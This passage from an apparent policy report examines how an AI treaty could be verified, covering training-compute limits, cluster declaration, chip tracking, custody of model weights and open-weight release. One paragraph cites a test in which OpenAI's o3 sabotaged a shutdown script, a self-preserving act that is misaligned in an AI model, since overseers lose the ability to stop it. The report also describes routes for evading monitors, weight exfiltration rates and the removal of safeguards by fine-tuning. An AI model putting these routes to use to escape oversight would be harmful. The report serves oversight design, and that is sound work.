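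Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, that would use this concentration. A country could import state-of-the-art chips only if an international AI agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agreement would start with a unique identity number for each chip and a central registry, then add records of every change of owner, random audits and, later, on-chip security features. It would regulate who may buy chips and place few controls on fabs, so its drafters would have to define "state-of-the-art" but not classify every wafer. Countries that can make their own chips would have less reason to join.

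Most of the key plants are in Taiwan, which few governments recognise as a state. The MIRI draft suggests following the way nuclear safeguards are handled there. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and IAEA inspectors work there under an arrangement that includes the United States.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks that tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold, but only while production stays concentrated. Ansari warns that there may not be enough time, because reliable metering on the chips themselves could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely, and by then there may be more manufacturers to watch.

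China is the main reason to expect more manufacturers. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as the year before. Each chip does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so that output would equal about 470,000 H100s in computing power, enough for more than 29,000 clusters at the MIRI draft's threshold for declaration. Actual output depends on how many dies work and how much memory Huawei can get. Huawei also said it would use high-bandwidth memory of its own design in chips due in 2026, which would weaken another bottleneck.

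Monitoring would still be possible despite these figures, because China's advanced production is also concentrated in a few large plants, and inspectors would have access to them under an agreement with China. But the figures weaken the argument that the rest of the world could control supply without China, or could do so by watching EUV machines. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines that many fabs around the world have. It has used that process to make both phone processors and AI chips for Huawei, so inspectors there would need the same annex as inspectors at TSMC.

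## Separating permitted use of AI chips from prohibited training

Inspectors who have tracked an AI chip from the fab to a declared data centre know where it is, but not whether it is being used to serve customers or to train a new model. The MIRI draft is probably the most detailed attempt so far to define this difference in treaty language.

No government has adopted the draft. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published it in November 2025, is an advocacy organisation that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The reason, according to its *Summary* of the draft, is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues ask readers to treat their numbers "only as guesses" that negotiators would revise. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) refers to another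 plan, the same group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is an international scheme to slow the most advanced AI development.

### Three limits on training

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text and other data, which they call pre-training. They then adjust it in smaller runs, called post-training, for example to make it follow instructions. The draft sets three limits:

- Above 10²² FLOP, a run needs approval and monitoring.
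- Above 10²³ FLOP, post-training is prohibited.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, all training is prohibited.

Anyone may do a smaller training run without telling the authorities. For a run that needs approval, the country must first give the Coalition Technical Body, the draft's inspection agency, all the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the run's FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must agree in writing before the run starts, and the run may use only methods on an approved list. The agency can later ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

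Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They limit training computation instead because it can be observed, much as the 1997 missile-defence texts used the speed of test targets. Their ban starts below the amount of computation developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Developers had published the weights of many of these models, so no treaty could recall them. The draft lets people keep using them but limits how far anyone can improve them. It counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so a developer cannot resume an old model's pre-training under the higher pre-training limit.

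Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a treaty also has to specify how to count operations. The draft uses either the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so 8-bit operations count in full. The definitions don't specify whether operations from successive runs on the same model are added together. If they aren't, a developer could split one prohibited run into several smaller ones, although each run above 10²² operations would still need both inspectors' approval.

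The agency may exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety testing, even above the ban's limit. These exemptions bring back a test of purpose, because someone has to decide whether a large medical model is only a medical model. Inspectors could at least examine the code and training data, which are better evidence than a government's assurances.

### Clusters of more than 16 chips

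A limit on training is useful only if other governments can find the chips that could be used to break it. The draft requires parties to declare every "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, and to accept monitoring there. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory might own. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and need not be declared, but adding a third in the same building would bring all three under monitoring.

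The time a cluster needs to reach a limit is

time = FLOP limit / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a real run achieves. An H100 can do about 1,978 trillion operations a second at FP8, a format that uses 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation, which they consider realistic but optimistic. At that rate, sixteen H100s do 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and reach 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. The table applies the same calculation to larger clusters.

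| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The cluster limit supports the general ban well, since few people would run undeclared chips for two years to train a model that was already out of date. It gives the post-training ban much less support, because the largest undeclared cluster could pass that limit in ten weeks. A declared data centre with 100,000 chips could break the general ban in an afternoon, so occasional visits would give no warning at all. (Breakout time to superintelligence itself is impossible to calculate, because nobody knows how much training it would take.)

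The draft's two versions define the cluster differently. The one on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies defines it only by computing speed. The longer paper also covers any cluster whose AI chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The memory limit is meant to hinder developers who spread one training run over many small clusters connected through the internet. With the usual methods, each cluster has to hold a copy of the whole model, so limiting a cluster's memory also limits the size of the model.

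The memory limit greatly reduces how many of some chips an owner can keep without declaring them. The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so two eight-chip H200 servers could stay undeclared under the website's definition but not under the paper's. An owner could keep 106 of NVIDIA's slower H20 chips undeclared if only speed counted, but only 13 under the memory limit, because each has 96 gigabytes. Many businesses buy such chips to run finished models, so the paper's version would bring more ordinary users under monitoring.

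Barnett thinks a memory cap might be enough to address distributed training. If it weren't, governments would have to lower the size allowed for undeclared clusters, and smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They set the limit at 16 partly because anything lower looked increasingly impossible to enforce, although the book behind the website had called eight clearly safe.

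### Presuming the aim of an unauthorised run

Article 1 of the draft bans the development of superintelligence, which Article 2 defines as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test a model for that, and few developers would admit to attempting it. Under the draft, AI development that breaks the training limits without the agency's authorisation is therefore "assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An accuser has to prove only the size of the run and the lack of authorisation.

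The 1997 missile-defence texts used a deeming rule to protect a party that stayed within agreed speeds, whereas MIRI's rule counts against the developer. The draft lets parties answer an attempt at superintelligence with sanctions and, only in an emergency or after trying everything else, with targeted cyber or military attacks. A company that underestimated the size of a commercial run could expose its country to these responses. An accused party gets five days to respond to an inquiry, but the draft does not let the developer rebut the rule by showing that its run was harmless.

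The word "limits" is also unclear. It probably refers to the two prohibitions, but a hostile government could argue that it includes the duty to report any run above 10²² FLOP. On that reading, a laboratory that forgot to report a week's work on 17 chips would count as having tried to build superintelligence.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a milder presumption. If a general-purpose model's training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, the law presumes the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model for serious risks, report incidents and keep it secure, but can still sell it.

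A wrong presumption under the EU law causes a company some expense and paperwork, so letting companies contest it does little harm. A treaty has better reason to avoid a rebuttable presumption, because a government that had broken the limit could spend months explaining its intentions while the training continued. The treaty could still excuse honest mistakes, as the 1974 understanding on nuclear tests did for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. A similar clause would add little risk, because a run 5 per cent over the limit is hardly more dangerous than one just below it.

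### How a fixed number ages

Uranium at 90 per cent is no more useful in a bomb today than it was in 1954. Training limits are less stable, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. If efficiency improves r times a year, then after t years a run of C FLOP does as much as a run of

C × rᵗ

does today. Scher and colleagues use a figure of three times a year. Barnett cites estimates from three to 60.

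| | Today | After two years at 3 times a year | After two years at 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth in today's terms | 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Limit needed to hold capability steady | 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10²⁴ run | 2 years | 81 days | 5 hours |

After two years at the lower rate, the largest lawful run would produce a model that would take about twice the computing of DeepSeek-R1 to train today. At the higher rate, the model would take more than a hundred times the computing that outside analysts think GPT-4 used. The highest estimate may not hold for every kind of ability or for two years in a row. But the results in the table differ by a factor of 400, so a drafter can't calculate in advance when the limit will stop being safe.

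Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, on its own reduced the computing needed about sevenfold. The draft lets the agency change the limits, but it relies mainly on restricting research into more efficient training. It also restricts work on better chips, although new chips weaken the definition less, because capacity in H100-equivalents means the same thing for every generation of hardware. A faster chip only makes it cheaper to reach the limit.

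The limits on computing would therefore last only as long as the limits on research, which are harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors check the code of monitored training runs for new methods, and that software scan requests to AI models for signs of forbidden research. Both would help at declared sites, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop an entirely different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

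### Training that resembles inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. The draft counts this as training, but much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is inference. The operator can run that inference on different chips from the ones that update the weights, and an inspector who looked only at the inference chips would see a model answering questions.

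The draft does not settle whether the operations spent on those attempts count towards the limit. It defines a training run as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", and a government could argue either that the attempts are part of this process or that they only supply data for it. On a related point, the preamble to the EU act counts the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data. A treaty should also count the computing used for attempts in reinforcement learning, because developers would otherwise have a reason to shift as much work as possible into them.

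Models can also improve without more training. Reasoning models give better answers when they work longer on each question, and the draft's FLOP limits do not apply because the weights stay the same. A treaty could prevent a developer from training a larger model, yet anyone with enough computing power could still get similar abilities by running a smaller one for longer. Barnett points out that if dangerous results required a great deal of such computing, only large clusters could produce them, and those would already be monitored.

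The draft allows inference on existing models because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that they could speed up the creation of superintelligence. This assumption has become outdated faster than the FLOP limits. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, wrote in 2026 that AI companies were racing to automate their own research. He argues that once a model can do this research, governments have to monitor inference as well as training. Monitoring inference is much harder, because a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few.

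### What inspectors can check now

To verify how chips are used, inspectors must establish whether an operator's account of its work is true and whether the work it describes is allowed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) treats these as separate problems. It proposes recording evidence of what enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides must trust. The record would help inspectors with both questions, but they would still need to interpret it.

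| Method | What it could establish | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power supply, sales records | Where large clusters are | Usable now |
| Inspectors and cameras on site | That chips are present, or switched off | Usable now |
| Checks on a chip's location and its buyer | That it has not gone astray | Possible within about a year |
| Measurements of power and network traffic | Whether chips are training or running a model | Research |
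| Repeating part of the declared work | Whether the declaration is true | Research |
| Controls built into the chip | What it is doing, even from a distance | Prototypes |

The third row comes from Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). They wrote for American export officials, but note that the same checks could help monitor an international agreement. They also cover ways to check for prohibited uses.

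Cameras have a good record in nuclear safeguards, where the IAEA operates more than 1,400 of them. A camera can show that nobody has removed a chip or plugged in a new cable, but a chip looks the same whatever it computes. Electrical measurements might reveal more, because training and inference draw power in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this idea on an NVIDIA H200 in a laboratory. A treaty would need the method to work across thousands of chips whose owner has a strong reason to disguise the pattern.

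Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so connecting them with slow cables would make large-scale training impractical while still letting the chips run models for customers. Research into training over slow connections is gradually making this method less effective too.

The timing of each check matters because large data centres can break the limits within hours. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes checks that catch prohibited work as it runs from audits that reveal false declarations afterwards. Of the eight proposals it compares, only the MIRI draft would gather chips into monitored facilities. Four would use controls on the chip and measurements outside it, and three would have inspectors repeat declared work.

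Scher and colleagues rely on an earlier estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that a capable state could not easily defeat. Barnett wrote in 2026 that monitoring methods still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Until they do, the draft requires operators to switch off any chips whose use the agency cannot verify. Inspectors could reliably confirm today that chips are off, but the world would lose the services those chips provide. The alternative is to let foreign inspectors stay in the data centres permanently.

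Inspection on that scale would expose secrets, because American and Chinese officials would check the training code of each other's companies. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that each gain in assurance may reveal something strategically valuable, and that trying to hide it leaves more doubt. It gives the example of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

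To make inspection more acceptable, the draft allows fewer foreign visitors at military and intelligence sites and relies more on automated checks there. But the automated methods are the least developed, and a rival would worry most about these sites. A short-notice inspection of a suspected secret site would need the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself.

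### The case against an agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. Their essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, does not name the MIRI draft. They think states should not treat AI as a weapon they can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts and institutions make American companies comply. As precedents for such cheating, they cite German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet breaches of arms treaties. China would also gain from slowing everyone else down, because it is behind in advanced chips and models.

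Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief, a fraudulent email and a protein design in one day "with no inspectable change in inventory". (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, and that they edited it.) Their example is about inference, which the MIRI draft mostly permits, so it does not show that inspectors would miss a large training run. The example is a stronger objection to the draft's assumption that existing models are safe to use. They note that in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown software flaws. A treaty that restricted only new training would leave such a model in use.

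They themselves want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and to develop AI as fast as possible. But they show how badly the present controls leak, citing alleged server smuggling through Singapore and attempts by Chinese organisations to use restricted chips through the cloud. Stricter enforcement would have to track chips and their users without inspectors in China. That tracking is also much of what a treaty would require.

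Scher and colleagues answered several of these objections before the essay appeared. Their draft assumes that the parties distrust each other, and has the United States and China each run its own verification effort with its own intelligence services. Barnett adds that the two sides in the Cold War accepted intrusive inspections under START despite their deep distrust. This precedent suggests that rivals may accept such inspections, but START's inspectors counted missiles and warheads, which are much easier to recognise than a training run.

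Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead, could leak secrets and lacks political support. They accept those drawbacks because they think superintelligence could kill everyone, whichever country builds it. A lead would offer little protection against that danger, but if they are wrong about it, the United States would have given up an important advantage for nothing. Dodge and Hochberg partly share the worry. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow the shutdown, and they describe AI systems as developing "a mind of their own".

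Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with domestic rules and then extending them abroad. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That may reduce the disadvantage of moving first, but it depends on how much of China's progress relies on American work. The US government is unlikely to try either course for now. According to VOA, Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

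## Defining who holds a model's weights

A limit on training does not restrict models that developers have already trained. If one of them turned out to be dangerous, governments would have to restrict the use of its weights, which are a file that anyone can copy. A treaty that did this would need to define which weights it covers, what counts as having custody of them, and what a party must do before it can claim to have given them up.

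### Why an inventory fails

Nuclear accounting relies on noticing that material is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Suppose a company declares three copies of a model in three data centres, and an employee copies one onto a drive and takes it home. Inspectors would still find the three declared copies. They could compute a digital fingerprint of each file to confirm that it is the declared model, but that would not reveal the fourth copy.

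In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. The counterpart to the inventory that each nuclear facility must submit is a list of hardware, including chips, memory, storage and network equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body could demand such a list. Even a perfect list would show only where someone could run a model, so a treaty on weights has to regulate what people do with them.

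| Act | Who can use the model afterwards | Can the holder reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a copy | The holder | Yes, but it is hard to prove |
| Running the model | The holder | Yes, by stopping |
| Fine-tuning it | The holder, who now has a second, different set of weights | Yes, but it is hard to prove |
| Renting out access | Customers, until the holder cuts them off | Yes |
| Transferring a copy | The holder and the recipient | Only if the recipient cooperates |
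| Publishing the weights | Anyone | No |
| Deleting a copy | Nobody, if it was the only one | Not if it was the only one |

A ban on possessing a model would still allow customers to rent access to it over the internet, which may give them nearly all of its capabilities. A ban on access would affect millions of ordinary users. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model while its weights stay on the company's servers. The customer then decides how the model behaves, so a treaty would have to specify whether the customer or the company is responsible for the result.

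Transfers of model weights are hard to detect. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that AI models almost always cross borders electronically, so export authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics instead of customs checks. Some researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

### Which weights are covered

Whether existing export controls cover a model depends mostly on its purpose. According to SIPRI, they can cover a model as "software" if it was specially designed or modified for a controlled item, such as a weapon, or as "technology" if it is required for that item to perform as it does. They can also cover an unlisted model that is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. A model trained on labelled images of military targets might meet these criteria, but a general-purpose model rarely would. Software and information in the public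 domain are usually exempt.

In January 2025 the US government instead set a numerical threshold, creating an export-control entry, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more. That is ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit on training. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and close allies. In May 2025, days before most of the wider rule was due to apply, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce that rule and would write a replacement. The January 2026 rule on the H200 concerns chips, and it is unclear whether any later rule has addressed weights.

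Because published weights were excluded, a developer would have needed a licence to send a model to one company in India, but not to post its weights online for anyone to download. Exempting weights that are already public makes sense, since requiring a licence for them would burden honest users without removing any copies. A treaty could exempt those weights and still restrict the publication of new ones.

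A threshold based on training computation is also hard to apply to a file. For a model that uses all its weights on every piece of text, a common approximation is

training FLOP = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. An inspector can work out N from the file but not D. Suppose three models have 100 billion weights each, and their developers trained them on 10, 100 and 200 trillion tokens. The files are the same size, but the first took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and falls below the EU threshold, the second took 6 × 10²⁵ and falls between the EU and US thresholds, and the third took 1.2 × 10²⁶ and exceeds both. The inspector would need the training records to tell them apart.

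The alternative is to test what the model can do. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting weights against the most capable states, takes this approach. It applies to "covered models", which pass capability thresholds chosen by the organisation that owns them. Letting the owner choose the thresholds is reasonable in a voluntary standard, since a company knows which of its models it most wants to protect, but in a treaty it would let each party decide how much of its own work to restrict.

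A common threshold would require common tests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for a Brussels think tank, found no generally accepted standard for deciding when a developer may publish an advanced model, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Barnett adds that tests often miss important abilities and that their results are hard to translate into a level of risk.

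Barnett's definition of a dangerous model covers any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to develop another that could, or be modified to do either. The last condition closes a loophole, but a tester would have to judge the model and every version that someone might make from it.

The third option is to cover a model because it was derived from another, for example by fine-tuning, compression or distillation. Fine-tuning adjusts the parent model's weights with further training. Compression stores the weights less precisely, which shrinks the file and usually makes the model only slightly worse. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the parent's answers, so the new model picks up some of the parent's abilities but contains none of its weights.

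| Model | Rule on training computation | Rule on tested capability | Rule on descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy of a covered model | Covered, since the training was the same | Covered, unless compression has damaged it | Covered |
| Copy fine-tuned to remove safeguards | Covered if the parent's computation counts | Covered | Covered |
| Small model distilled from a covered one | Usually not covered | Depends on the tests | Covered only if the rule includes distillation |
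| Unrelated model, just as capable but cheaper to train | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

Fine-tuning is the strongest reason for the definition to cover models derived from the original weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning costing less than a dollar compromised a model's safeguards. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change is significant. They suggest a threshold of a third of the computation used to train the original, but Gomes points out that the most dangerous changes need far less.

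A rule that covers every model descended from a restricted one could become unmanageable, though. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and users increasingly posted versions they had adapted from others. Fine-tuned weights usually stay numerically close to the parent's, so an expert with both files can often show the connection. Distillation is the hardest case because the new model learns from the parent's answers and has weights of its own. A rule that included every model trained this way might cover even a small customer-service program.

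A drafter could treat fine-tuned and compressed copies as the parent model unless the holder shows that they are much weaker, and judge distilled models on their own test results. The holder would then bear the burden of proof for copies, which are easy to trace to the parent, while inspectors would bear it for distilled models, which are harder to trace.

### What counts as custody

Suppose an American company owns a model, a data centre in Norway stores the encrypted weights, and a bank in Brazil pays to use the model. The data centre can't read the weights, the bank receives only the model's answers, and the company has the key but may not have a copy of the weights in its own building. In ordinary speech, any of the three might be called the holder. Under a definition based on control, the holder would be the American company, because it decides where readable copies exist and who can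 run them.

The NPT draws a similar distinction. Article I forbids the nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons or "control over such weapons". The United States keeps nuclear bombs under American guard at bases in several European countries, and maintains that this is not a transfer because it keeps control of them. Russia has disputed that reading. The same dispute could arise under a treaty on weights whenever one country's model runs in another country's data centre, so the treaty should specify what counts as evidence of control.

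The SL5 standard describes in the most detail what such evidence might look like. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term the RAND Corporation introduced in 2024. Security at this level is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which the standard compares to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. Thiergart and colleagues published a preliminary draft, version 0.1, in March 2026. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

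The standard would keep covered weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of computers inside a larger private network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave must be in a single facility. A company may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly. Only tested and cryptographically signed software may run inside, and programmers may not write and run code there interactively. Two cleared people must be present whenever anyone enters the secure area, and two people must approve important operations on the weights.

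Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so even if every other defence failed, a thief with network access would need a long time to get the whole model out. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives under physical guard. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. They speculatively suggest that staff could instead carry updates between sites once a day.

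The standard gives no figure for the limit. Each organisation is supposed to set one according to the size of its model and the threat it faces, and Thiergart and colleagues list the number among their open questions. The time needed to move a model out is

time = size in bits / rate in bits per second

One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. The rates in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how much depends on the missing number.

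| Assumed limit | Time for 1 TB to leave | Time if compression halves the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 15 months |

If the company needed three months to notice the leak, a limit of one megabit a second would leave it almost no time to react, and the thief could halve the transfer time by compressing the file first. At 100 kilobits a second, the company would have at least a year to react. If a company kept the model in ten enclaves, a thief could send out parts of it from all ten at once, so a treaty would have to cap the total rate for a model instead of the rate for each enclave.

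A lower limit also restricts honest use. A limit of one megabit a second allows about 20,000 words of plain English a second, enough for roughly 400 conversations at once if the model writes 50 words a second in each. A limit of 100 kilobits a second allows about 40 conversations. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. They designed the standard mainly for a company that uses its best models for its own research, and it would not let the company serve a covered model to the public over the internet. The limit works only while models are much larger than the output people need from them.

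The standard assumes that the holder wants to keep the weights inside the facility, so a treaty would have to add to it. The standard protects a company from spies and disloyal staff, but a government that wanted a secret copy could order the company to carry one out on a drive. The company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify the facility, and Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

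Several of the rules would still be useful for foreign inspections. An inspector could confirm that an enclave occupies one building, trace the cables that leave it, and seal the device that limits the data rate, all without seeing the weights or the company's code. The standard already allows people without clearance to enter under constant escort, and foreign inspectors would probably have to enter the same way. They still could not rule out a second copy of the weights elsewhere.

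### Hardware that holds the weights

Another way to control weights is to keep them from existing in readable form outside special hardware. In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked areas of AI security by importance. Hardware that protects a model while it runs came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for holding weights came eighth. The SL5 standard describes how an AI chip with such protection would work:

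1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which serves as its identity.
2. When the chip starts, it records which basic software it has loaded and signs the record with a protected key, so that someone elsewhere can check it.
3. The weights arrive encrypted. The chip blocks the host computer from the relevant memory and only then decrypts them.
4. The chip runs only signed programs and encrypts its data again before the host can read them.

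No chip on sale does all of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for part of the protection, and the security claims for commercial chips do not cover physical attacks. New security features take years to design, so companies would have to ask for them well before they needed them.

Two governments might use the same hardware to support an agreement that covered weights may exist unencrypted only inside approved modules at declared sites. Each module would report its identity and the software it was running, and the governments could split the decryption key so that neither could load the model somewhere new without the other. Gomes lists a related idea, hardware that allows only one instance of a model to run, as a defence against secret large-scale use. Gomes also thinks hardware controls would need an international institution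 with a role like the IAEA's.

Hardware must meet stricter requirements to support a promise between rivals than to protect against theft. The chips would accept basic software signed by their manufacturer, which would probably be a company in one of the two countries. China would have little reason to trust a module whose maker could be ordered to sign software that leaked the weights. Barnett notes that a developer might also try to extract weights from its own secure hardware, and would find this much easier than an outsider would.

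Even an unbreakable module proves only that the copy inside it is safe. The developer may have saved another copy before loading that one. Preventing this would require keeping the weights inside sealed hardware, across thousands of chips, from the first step of training. That could work for a future model trained under inspection, but it is too late for models that already exist.

### What ends custody

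A party to an arms treaty can give up a missile by cutting it in half while inspectors watch. Inspectors could watch a company wipe or shred the drives that hold a model's weights, but they wouldn't know whether other copies existed. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an "unsolved problem".

Ordinary training makes the problem worse because developers store many copies of the weights on different chips and save many intermediate versions. A large model has therefore existed in many places by the time it is finished. Tamper-proof logs would help, but they would not record a copy that someone had extracted by observing the hardware. As a result, even a government that had deleted every copy might be unable to convince others that it had.

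Barnett concludes that creating a dangerous model should at least lead to monitoring of the developer's chip use and continued surveillance in case the weights leak. A copy may still have leaked before the surveillance began. Barnett also thinks it is much easier never to train such a model than to contain it afterwards.

A treaty could presume that a party that has once held a covered model still holds it. The party would remain subject to inspection even after announcing that it had deleted the weights. This would avoid the need to prove that no copy exists, but parties would have little reason to delete the weights, and some might prefer never to declare the model. To soften the rule, the treaty could end inspections after several years, when algorithmic progress might have left the old model no more capable than those anyone could lawfully train.

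The MIRI draft mostly avoids this difficulty by limiting training. Scher and colleagues list no control on the weights of existing models among the main components. Article I, which reserves certain chips and the capacity to make them for the agreement's parties, does not mention weights either. The inspection agency could ask for copies of partly trained models, so it would need to securely store some of the most sensitive files in the world.

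This leaves a gap for small clusters. The paper's version of the draft lets an owner keep undeclared AI chips with up to 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Barnett estimates that the weights of the leading open models take up around one terabyte, so such a model would fit and leave about 280 gigabytes for the working memory it needs to run. Compressing the weights makes room for larger models.

| Bits per weight | Size of a model with a trillion weights | Most weights that fit in 1,280 GB |
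|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 640 billion |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 1.28 trillion |
| 4 | 500 GB | 2.56 trillion |

The version that limits only computing speed would let an owner keep far more memory undeclared, about ten terabytes across 106 H20 chips.

The gap follows from the draft's choice to limit training and leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on inference would be more invasive. For example, a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per weight. To keep it off undeclared chips, a treaty would have to lower the memory limit below that size, which is about the memory of six H100s. A standard server with eight H100s would then have to be declared. There are a great many of these servers, and inspectors would have trouble finding them.

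### The dispute over open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get a copy, so the question of who holds them no longer applies. Whether a treaty should restrict publication depends on who benefits from open weights and how dangerous future models become.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues for openness from the position of countries that cannot train advanced models. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. One study found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, and only 30 of those countries offered the graphics processors that AI needs. A government elsewhere can download an open model, adapt it to its own language and laws, and run a small version on ordinary servers. Without open weights, it has to send its data to a foreign company that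 could change the terms or cut it off.

Gomes also thinks that restrictions may move the danger instead of reducing it. People denied a model through official channels may turn to informal copies, or to providers outside Western regulation, where nobody can observe what they do. Customers can also weaken a closed model's safeguards if the provider lets them fine-tune it. Gomes therefore wants to keep weights widely available, put the safeguards in chips, test models before release, and make those who deploy modified models legally liable.

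The evidence for displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade chip restrictions and office rules, but not that a ban on publishing the most capable models would leave the world less safe. The proposed remedy also depends on chips that people do not yet own. Many open models already run on consumer hardware that lacks the necessary controls, and Gomes accepts that older hardware is a problem for the transition.

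Özcan and colleagues reply that a company that rents out access to a model can correct a mistake the next day, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, or may weaken them by accident when they fine-tune it. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

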